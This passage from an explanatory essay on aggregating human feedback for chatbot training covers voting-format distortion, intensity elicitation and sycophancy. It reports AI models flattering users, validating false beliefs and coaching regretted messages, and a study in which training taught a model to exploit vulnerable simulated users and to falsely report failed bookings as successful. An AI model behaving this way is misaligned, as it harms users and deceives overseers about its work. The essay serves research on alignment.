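| 0.5 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 40 |

A threshold of 0.5 picks the wrong response, and the other two pick the right one. If the developer gave each person a random threshold between 0 and 1, the chance of approving a response would equal its utility, and the approvals would again average 37% and 63%. People wouldn't have to randomise anything themselves, but they would have to understand what "worth at least 0.4" means, which is harder. A developer could try a series of descriptions, from "better than no answer" to "I couldn't ask for more", but these might not be evenly spaced.

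Latifian and Voudouris (2024), in *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Matching*, cite a proof that one well-chosen threshold is enough for distortion that grows like $\sqrt{m}$. This matches the best random rules for rankings up to small factors, without requiring people to order anything. Their own work is about assigning items to people, such as papers to reviewers, and shows that each extra threshold further reduces the worst-case distortion for that problem.

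A developer can also collect a few utilities from each person along with their ranking. Anshelevich and colleagues describe a method in which each person gives the utility of just one option, which reduces the growth of the distortion from $m^2$ to $m$. If the number of utilities each person gives grows like $(\log m)^2$, the distortion stays below a constant, however long the list.

### Distortion over distances

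Distortion figures are much lower in another branch of this research because it measures distance rather than utility. It places people and options as points in a space, such as a political spectrum, and uses the distance between a person and an option to measure how badly the option serves that person. Distortion is the total distance from people to the chosen option divided by their total distance to the best one. These figures aren't comparable with those for utility. If the best response is at an average distance of 0.1 and the chosen one is at 0.3, the distortion over distances is 3. If utility is 1 minus distance, the same two responses are worth 0.9 and 0.7, a ratio of about 1.3.

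Distances also rule out some kinds of disagreement. If two people are both close to A, and one of them is also close to B, the other can't be far from B. That is reasonable for the length of a chatbot's answer, but less so for the whole answer. Two people might like the same answer, one for its accuracy and the other for its jokes, and disagree completely about the next one.

Under this assumption, the best non-random rule for full rankings has a distortion of 3, however many options there are. With top-k lists, the worst-case distortion of non-random rules grows like $m/k$, so reporting two places instead of one roughly halves it.

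With approvals, distortion depends heavily on how many people approve the best option. Pierczyński and Skowron (2019), in *Approval-Based Elections and Distortion of Voting Rules*, assume that everyone approves all the options within the same distance of themselves. If between a quarter and a half of people approve the best option, the distortion is 3. It rises to 9 if only 10% approve it and to 6 if 80% do, and it has no limit if everyone or nobody does.

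Asking for a fixed number of approvals removes the guarantee altogether. If everyone's ideal answer is A but the interface makes each person approve two answers, they can all approve B as well, and B then ties with A however far it is from what anyone wants. Counting top-k sets as approvals has this flaw.

Frank and Peters (2026), in *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls*, solve the problem by first asking people for their favourite. Each person then approves options from the top of their ranking down, until at least 38.2% of people have their favourite among the approved options. Suppose A, B, C and D are the favourites of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people. Someone who likes A best approves only A, while someone who ranks them D, C, B, A approves D, C and B, because D and C together are the favourites of only 30%.

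The protocol has a distortion over distances of $2 + \sqrt{5}$, or about 4.24. Frank and Peters prove that no approval method based on this kind of poll can do better if it treats all voters alike. Full rankings can achieve a lower distortion of 3, and the protocol needs two rounds of questions about the same list. Asking twice might be practical for a few important prompts, such as contested political questions, but hardly for the millions of ordinary ones.

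### The case for collecting intensity

If the missing information is how much people care, a developer could ask them. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue for this in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, though they are concerned with trade-offs between prompts, not between people. If one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt and another has slightly better style on two other prompts, the second model wins two of the three comparisons even though the first is clearly better.

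No algorithm can always choose the best model from a record of which response is better on each prompt. The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose model A responds better to the first prompt and model B responds better to the second. A developer who cares mostly about the first prompt wants model A, and one who cares mostly about the second wants model B, but both give identical answers to every comparison. Any algorithm therefore gives them the same model, which is wrong for one of them.

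To measure the intensity of preferences, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators the most they would hypothetically pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. In some cases, the annotators instead compared each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1. They made more than 25,000 judgements and reported that the extra question added roughly 6–10% to the time. The researchers then divided each annotator's answers by the standard deviation of those answers to put everyone on the same scale.

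Training uses a variant of DPO. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the policy's implied scores for the better and worse response, and $v$ is the stated amount, the loss is

$$\big(g_w - g_l - v\big)^2$$

Plain DPO keeps pushing the two scores apart regardless of how large the improvement is. This loss has a target gap of $v$, so a trivial improvement requires only a small change in the policy.

The clearest test used pairs of models that differed on three prompts, so annotators could judge which model they preferred overall. Training on stated amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on stated amounts was right 92% of the time.

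The evidence from full training runs is weaker. With a 7-billion-parameter model, both methods favoured the better response on about 51% of held-out pairs. With each pair weighted by the stated amount, the new method scored 57% and DPO 53%. The new method also did better on differences of substance and worse on differences of style, as expected if it gives more weight to what matters. But these scores changed a lot with the penalty strength, and at $\beta = 0.25$ both methods favoured the better response only 34% of the time, which is below chance. A gap of a few points therefore isn't very convincing. Meta's decision to drop preference strength from its training is another reason for caution.

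### Are intensities comparable, and are they honest?

Whitfill and Slocum are trying to learn one developer's priorities. Using intensities to settle disagreements between people is much harder. Suppose one person would pay between 10 cents and a dollar for most improvements, and another would pay between one and ten dollars. Dividing each person's amounts by their spread gives the two people equal weight. That is right if the second person would pay more only because they are richer. But if the second person relies on the chatbot for medical questions and the first uses it for trivia, the division removes the difference the developer wanted to measure. The developer can't tell from the amounts alone which explanation is true.

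Pairwise choices have this problem too, but it is harder to see. In Bradley-Terry, estimates of intensity depend on how often people make mistakes, so a careful person appears to care more. In the wifi example, B won at $s = 5$ because the 60 people with a slight preference for A often picked B by mistake. If those 60 were more careful, with $s = 20$, A would get 54% of the votes and win, even though nobody's utilities had changed. A developer who wants the highest average utility has to compare people's intensities somehow, and asking about them at least makes the assumption visible.

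Exaggeration is a more serious objection when annotators have a stake in the result. If the 60 people who slightly prefer A claimed that A was worth 1 to them and B was worth 0, the reported average for A would rise to 0.64 and B's would fall to 0.36. In a simple majority vote between two responses, nobody can gain by lying. Anshelevich and colleagues report that in several settings, the best methods that give people no reason to lie use essentially only the order of their preferences. Hired annotators who will never use the chatbot have little reason to exaggerate, so asking them for intensities seems worth the small extra effort. But users who know their ratings will shape the answers they get have a reason to give everything they dislike the lowest possible score.

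## Do the preferences people express match what they value?

Often they do, but people can sincerely approve of a response that is bad for them or for someone else. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their sister forgot their birthday and asks whether it would be fair to cut her off. Response A says it would be fair and drafts a message cutting her off. Response B acknowledges the hurt and suggests asking the sister what happened. The user gives A a thumbs-up.

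Training on that thumbs-up could be a mistake for several reasons. The user might send the message and regret it a week later. They might not have known something that would have changed their mind, such as that the sister was in hospital. The sister may also have the most to lose, but she has no chance to give feedback.

### Approval now, regret later

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. This tendency to agree with users when they need correcting is called sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday in response to this behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

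The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But user feedback can favour agreeable responses. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), gave a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account shows that the thumbs data alone would have caused the problem.

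Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, although none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, so OpenAI released the model. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so quick reactions of the same kind had helped both to train the model and to justify its release.

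OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when user trials look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early, but it didn't promise to stop training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Evidence from Claude users also suggests that approval and later judgement can differ. *Who's in Charge?* looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations. In separate data from users who chose to leave feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got thumbs-ups at an above-average rate.

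In about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, often to partners or relatives, and many later expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". In another group of about 50, people had come to believe conspiracy theories or other falsehoods that Claude had validated, and most still believed them. Asking people again later would reveal the regret in the first group but miss most of the harm in the second.

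### Training that singles out vulnerable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model is trained to get this kind of approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks from simulated users. The roughly 128,000 starting prompts covered four settings: therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions.

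When every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to give them within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and violence in the therapy setting and agreed with extreme views in the political one. The researchers then made only some of the therapy users exploitable. These users' backgrounds suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' backgrounds suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and treat everybody else properly.

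A calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose 2% of users are exploitable and reward encouragement with +1 and good advice with −1, while everyone else does the reverse. Giving everybody good advice earns an average of 0.96. Encouraging the exploitable users and giving everyone else good advice earns 1. The harmful behaviour adds only 0.04 to the average reward, but nothing in the reward penalises it.

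Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change, and when 2% of users were exploitable, they showed no difference from the original model. Mixing in safety data didn't help much in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings but backfired in the booking example below.

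All of these users were language models that the researchers had told how to react, and Williams and colleagues admit that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn through training to identify and exploit such users if they exist, but not how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to relapse.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

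Training can also turn a small bias in ordinary annotators into a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let $p$ be the chance that the reference policy endorses it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses that endorse the belief, and $m_0$ the average over responses that don't. Training then changes the chance of endorsement by

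$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Suppose the reference policy endorses the belief 20% of the time, and annotators prefer an endorsement to a correction 55% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, endorsements then score 0.2 higher than corrections. Training raises the endorsement rate to only 23% with $\beta = 1$, but to 65% with $\beta = 0.1$. A model that initially endorses the belief one time in 1,000 would still do so less than 1% of the time even with $\beta = 0.1$, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is tiny. The risk is therefore greatest on questions where the model already gives both answers fairly often.

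Annotators who favour endorsement in most pairs don't always produce this bias. The average scores depend on the average log-odds across pairs in which one response endorses the belief and the other corrects it. If annotators favour the endorsement 55% of the time in nine such pairs, but only 5% of the time in a tenth, the tenth pair outweighs the other nine, and corrections score higher on average.

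To see how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues added false hints, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

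The researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response endorses a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop training from making endorsement more common. In the example above, it would be 0.2. They prove that this changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they haven't trained a model with it. The method needs software that can recognise false beliefs and subtle agreement with them.

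Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, since that person may share the mistake. If so, thumbs-up buttons are especially risky, because the person clicking them normally wrote the prompt.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to measure how agreeable the preferred and rejected responses were in three datasets of human choices. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public comparison data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right, so sycophancy can't be blamed simply on people liking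 flattery. But as the example above shows, a small preference can have a large effect after training.

### Errors that annotators can't see

In the booking setting, the simulated user asked the model to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, because admitting the error got worse ratings. When Williams and colleagues filtered out harmful conversations, the model stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather. Real users would eventually discover that they had no ticket, but probably after giving feedback.

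Real annotators face the same problem whenever checking an answer takes more effort than reading it. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF made models better at convincing human annotators that wrong answers to factual and coding questions were right.

Citations are a clear test because they look like evidence whether or not they support the claim. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed people's choices between answers from AI systems that search the web. People rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as ones that supported the claim (weights of 0.27 and 0.29 in a statistical model of the votes). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. An AI system may therefore win nearly as many votes by linking to an unrelated article as by finding one that supports its claim.

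Preferences differ between audiences. *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers about scientific literature, found that its users clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. Length also influenced their votes less than it did in Search Arena (a weight of 0.141 versus 0.33). People who ask about scientific papers may be more willing or able to check the citations. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), by contrast, tended to treat dense answers with many references as good, and the density sometimes hid factual errors and contradictions.

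Annotators may not notice even a large change in what they are judging. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant chose a response that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected response, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

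Wu takes this as evidence that people construct preferences while answering, rather than recalling stable ones. That goes a little too far. The explanation page showed only one response, so some participants may have forgotten which they had picked, and their original choices could still have been sensible. Real training pipelines also don't swap people's choices. The experiment does show that a fluent explanation is weak evidence that an annotator has checked a response.

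Ordinary quality checks may also miss bad labels. When Wu randomly reversed 10% of the labels in a reward model's training data, the model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With half the labels reversed, which leaves no information about people's preferences, the model still tended to score longer responses higher. Reversing the 30% of labels on pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact.

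### People who are affected but not asked

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that a developer should first consider everyone the system will affect and then decide whom to ask for feedback. In practice, developers have mostly recruited annotators through online work platforms. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing the methods that select representative citizens' assemblies, or letting people elect or appoint someone to give feedback for them. Small children would need someone to represent them.

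The preferences people express can depend heavily on who they are and what role they are in. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, people in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable response, with a gap of 23.4 points. The gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers acted as users, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, a slight preference for less agreement.

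Annotators for Community Alignment choose among four responses instead of two, which could explain the result, but the people, prompts and responses also differed. In 70% of the pairs that the researchers made from the four-way choices, the two responses were equally agreeable, which left less room for any preference to appear. Isolating the effect of the format would require showing the same responses to the same kind of people in both formats.

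Even a perfect sample of users would leave out people who never use the chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, the conversations that risked replacing users' moral judgement were most often about people in the users' lives. Working only from users' accounts, Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and in some cases told users to leave them, and the partners had no way to rate those responses.

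In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted short stories. Most users might enjoy it, but a developer who asks only what users would enjoy won't learn that the writers object, however many votes are collected. The researchers suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto. When the question is whether a response is harmful, they would sometimes give priority to the people most exposed to the harm, partly because those people are likely to understand it better.

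### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which would apply even if developers asked everyone. They argue that a preference contains too little information to represent a value, because it shows that someone ranks one option above another but not why. One annotator might choose the cautious response about the sister because it is kinder, and another because it is shorter. They make the same choice, but their reasons would favor different responses if the kinder one were longer.

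On this account, people first judge options by separate values, such as honesty and kindness, then weigh those values against each other and choose. How they weigh them depends on the situation, and sometimes they can't, as in the earlier example about putting a parent in a care home. A single reward score can't represent such a failure, because one option's score must be higher than, lower than or equal to the other's.

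Preferences also change as people learn new facts, take up new ways of life and get used to what is available. This makes it hard to say which of a person's preferences an assistant should satisfy, particularly if the assistant helped to change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that how well a system satisfies expressed preferences doesn't show whether it respects people's agency or succeeds by shaping what they want. For example, if months of conversation persuade a user that only the chatbot understands them, their high ratings will be sincere even though the chatbot shaped the preference behind them.

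Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their roles, much as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant would admit when it doesn't know what someone wants, leave hard personal choices to them, put their considered values above a passing request, and refuse to harm others. The people affected would negotiate these standards, which could differ between systems.

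They point out that much of RLHF already works this way, whatever developers call it. Annotators usually judge whether a response is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they personally would enjoy it, so their choices are evidence about how to apply a standard. This is a good reason to choose the question for annotators carefully. It also means the two approaches differ less than the philosophical language suggests.

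The proposal is less convincing on how to settle disagreements about the standards. Almost everyone would agree that a good assistant respects a user's values, but they might still disagree about whether it should help somebody cut off a relative. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on norms is easier than agreeing on how to compare everybody's welfare, and that people can use different systems when no one else is harmed. When people don't actually agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would consider what people would hypothetically agree to. That seems risky because it gives a lot of power to whoever decides what that agreement would be.

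Conitzer and colleagues start from this kind of disagreement. They argue that social choice theory should guide whom developers ask, what format the feedback takes and how they combine it. They expect this to make systems fairer and more widely accepted, and to catch considerations that a narrow group would miss. One of their proposals trains a model to predict each person's ratings from the response and some facts about the person. A developer could then simulate a representative population and combine the predicted ratings with an openly chosen rule. This would make it clear how the ratings are combined, but predictions based on people's characteristics would replace some real people's ratings.

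Feedback in this approach doesn't have to be about personal tastes. People could vote on principles, or the principles could act as the voters, as Hollender and Kraiczy imagine, with a separate model rating responses by each one. Negotiating standards requires a way to combine people's views, and social choice theory can supply one. Before a voting rule can be used, someone must decide who may vote and on what question. Halpern and colleagues similarly describe alignment as a search for fair principles for including the different values people hold.

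The sharper disagreement is about when to overrule feedback that seems mistaken. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences can be normatively unacceptable, in which case a standard may override them. Conitzer and colleagues are more wary. They ask whether the "true" values supposedly behind biased answers are real, and warn that developers could use "corrections" to remove inconvenient feedback. Both concerns are reasonable. OpenAI ran into trouble by training on every thumbs-up, but feedback serves no purpose if a company can dismiss any complaint as bias.

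### Can better evidence rescue preferences?

A defender of preference training can accept most of these criticisms. Nobody can observe values directly, and every alternative, including a written standard, comes from somebody's judgement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences can serve as proxies for values, although not as the target. User feedback also helped OpenAI recognise the problem with GPT-4o within two days of the full release. The practical question is then how to improve the evidence.

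One way to handle a mismatch between people's expressed preferences and their values is to aim for informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more or had thought longer. This works well when the problem is a missing fact. For example, if a user had known that their sister was in hospital, they would probably have preferred a more cautious response. It works less well when the person's values have changed, because it isn't obvious whether their earlier or later self is better informed.

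Changing what annotators are asked can also help. Wu recommends having them state their criteria before they choose, and checking whether their choices are consistent. Asking for criteria beforehand seems more promising than asking for reasons afterwards, because Wu's participants easily justified responses they had rejected.

Developers can also use constitutional AI, in which they write principles and an AI model judges responses by them. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for such methods, which could avoid inheriting annotators' biases. But principles can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They trained a small Llama model using grading instructions that emphasised these values, and compared it with versions trained on instructions that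 suppressed them. Emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Values picked at random had effects in both directions, so the wording of the principles matters more than simply having them.

### What a different format could fix

Replacing pairwise choices with top-k lists or approvals wouldn't solve these problems by itself, because the richer formats record more information about the same reactions. A user who likes being told they are right will choose the flattering response from a pair, rank it first out of four and mark it acceptable.

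Asking for feedback later could help more. A chatbot could ask a week later whether the user was glad to have sent the message. This would catch regret like that in *Who's in Charge?*, though many people wouldn't reply and other events would affect the answers. It wouldn't catch a false belief that the user still holds.

Separate marks would help distinguish liking a response from judging it. Instead of giving one thumbs-up, an annotator could say whether they enjoyed the response, whether it was accurate and whether it was fair to other people. A developer could then reward enjoyment only when the response passes the other tests, much as Meta's researchers suggested for heart reactions. With a "can't tell" button, alongside the "can't compare" one suggested earlier, an annotator could report that they don't know whether the flight was booked, but they would need the booking record to find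 out.

Asking people "Would a good adviser say this?" instead of "Which do you prefer?" would partly meet Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objection, because it asks for a judgement about a role. Short written reasons could help show which values lie behind each answer. People would still disagree about what a good adviser does, and the developer would still have to choose how to combine their answers.

A rating scale can't collect the views of people who never see it, so to take account of the sister, a developer has to recruit people in her position, give them a say over the rules, or protect them with a rule that users' approval can't override. A feedback format also can't show whether a preference would have existed without the chatbot. Finding that out requires comparing users with people who used a different version or none, and even then somebody has to decide which kinds of influence are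 acceptable.
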